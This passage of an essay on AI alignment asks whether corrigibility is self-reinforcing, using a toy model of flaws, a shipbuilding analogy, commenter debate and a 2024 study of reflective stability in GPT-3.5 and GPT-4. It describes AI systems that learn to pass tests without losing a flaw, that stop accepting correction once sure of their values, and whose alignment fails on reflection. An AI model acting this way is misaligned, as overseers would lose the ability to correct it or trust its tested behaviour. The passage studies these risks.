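The post that opened the discussion gives reasons to doubt that an agent can learn enough to satisfy the second premise. People know more about being helpful than they can put into words. If an agent learns from them only in small, safe pieces, it misses much of this knowledge and interprets requests too literally without noticing. If it learns through longer and richer exchanges, it may distort the judgments of the people it is learning from and then learn from those judgments.

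For the third premise, a simple model shows how a basin could arise. Let x be the share of all possible flaws that the agent has. Suppose that each round fixes a fraction 0.5·(1 − x) of them, because a more flawed agent finds or reports fewer of its flaws, and that the changes add 0.08:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t)·(1 − x(t)) + 0.08

If the share of flaws starts below 0.8, it settles at 0.2. If it starts above 0.8, it rises until the agent has every flaw. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the agent doesn't have to start out nearly perfect, and that staying in the basin doesn't make it perfect.

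### Flaws that testing misses

A critique posted in December 2025 argues that developers can fix the flaws they see, but that this is not enough. Its example is a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake and must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests soon reveal every leak. After that, more trips on the lake reveal nothing new, so the builder needs a theory of waves, rust and human error.

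An AI would face the most difficult conditions after it has helped run many large research projects, improved itself and thought at length about its own situation. Developers who train away a bad behaviour often don't know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. The AI could report the flaws it notices, but it would also have to guess how it will think after experiences it hasn't had yet. The critic concludes that corrigibility developed by testing alone is almost certain to fail under such changes, but would be more hopeful if developers could reliably read an AI's beliefs and desires.

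This is an objection to the residual, which developers measure under test conditions even though the requirement applies under other conditions. The model with 20 hidden flaws would also look finished, and more rounds of the same training would not help.

One commenter asked why an AI couldn't encounter a problem and report it before the problem changed its behaviour. The critic conceded that this can happen, for instance if the AI gradually changes its estimate of how much its overseer knows, but said that a person who notices that a habit is pointless usually stops endorsing it at once, which leaves little time for a warning. The commenter replied that breaking the habit can still take years, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. The critic accepted the comparison and likened the developers to a pastor, who sometimes notices the doubts in time.

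Another commenter expected the AI to do more of the correcting as it becomes more capable. An agent that wants to serve people and knows it may misunderstand them has a reason to ask questions and study their wishes. Enough contrary evidence should make it look for a new explanation, however sure it is. The critic answered that such an agent stops accepting corrections once it believes it has learned what people want, which is dangerous if its method of learning was wrong. The commenter agreed that the AI would eventually stop deferring, but thought that by then it would understand human values at least as well as people could explain them.

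The same commenter pointed out that shipbuilders can simulate ten years of rust in about a month by putting damaged joints in warm seawater. Developers might find similar shortcuts for AI. The seawater test works because engineers know how warmth speeds up corrosion, but nobody yet knows which short experiment would reproduce the effect of years of self-improvement on an AI's values. The critic's near certainty of failure also comes from imagining designs that would pass every test and fail later, rather than from measurement, and the critic admits that this exercise can produce too many implausible flaws.

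### A bad start and a changed rule

The argument for a basin is about different starting points under a fixed rule, but the rule itself can also change. The alignment researcher Paul Bricman calls a process stable if different starting points lead to the same outcome, and structurally stable if a slight change in its rule leaves the outcome much the same.

The program that solves 7x = 1 has both properties. If it starts from a far-off guess of 5, its next answers are 0.24 and 0.1448, and it soon reaches the right value. If its multiplier is 0.13 instead of 0.14, it converges to the same answer more slowly.

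In the model of the agent's flaws, the effect of a bad start can fade even though a small change to the model's rule would greatly change the outcome. If each round adds 0.12 instead of 0.08, the share of flaws settles at 0.4 from any start below 0.6. If each round adds 0.13, the share cannot settle at any level, and the agent eventually has every flaw. From a start of 0.2, the share after ten rounds is 0.36 when each round adds 0.12 and 0.42 when each adds 0.13, so a short test would hardly distinguish the two.

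This matters for self-updates because developers change their training methods from one version to the next, and an agent that revises its own update procedure changes the rule directly. If many starting points lead to good behaviour under today's method, that is only weak evidence that they will under next year's.

Bricman suggests running a training process from many different starting points and measuring how much the results differ. If paraphrasing one of the initial instructions changes the outcome a lot, people should write that instruction more carefully. But agreement among the results does not make them right, because they can all have the same bad values. A process that reliably removes differences between starting points would also undo later attempts to improve those values.

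### Alignment that may not survive reflection

A rule can also change when an agent starts to examine its own goals. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that behave well only as long as they don't examine their goals. An agent's alignment is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. Most current alignment methods, including RLHF, are not designed to produce reflective stability.

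Lucassen and colleagues suspect that the ability to handle long tasks could weaken alignment that is not reflectively stable. Suppose an agent is searching an archive for a report it is writing to help its user. If the archive is useless, a good planner stops searching it and looks elsewhere. Ideally, it reconsiders a goal exactly when doing so would change what it does next. But if the agent would give up its wish to help after thinking about it, reconsidering that wish would also change what it does next. A planner that applied the ideal rule to all its goals would reconsider that one too.

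People are some evidence against this. They manage long projects well but often fail to re-examine their highest goals, so an agent might also plan well without questioning its goals.

Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They had the models start solving quadratic equations by factoring, which often leads nowhere, and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as the ideal rule would predict, but GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

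In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. Their choices sometimes formed cycles, in which they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, however they phrased the question, but GPT-3.5 did not. Lucassen and colleagues call the results very preliminary and leave open whether more capable models are approaching stable, corrigible preferences or becoming harder to correct.

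An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can become consistent by dropping any one of these preferences. If it drops its preference for C over A, it ends up liking A best. Dropping A over B puts B first, and dropping B over C puts C first. All three results are equally consistent, so a wish to be consistent doesn't settle which one is right. That depends on what the agent's users want, which it can't find out by checking its preferences against one another.
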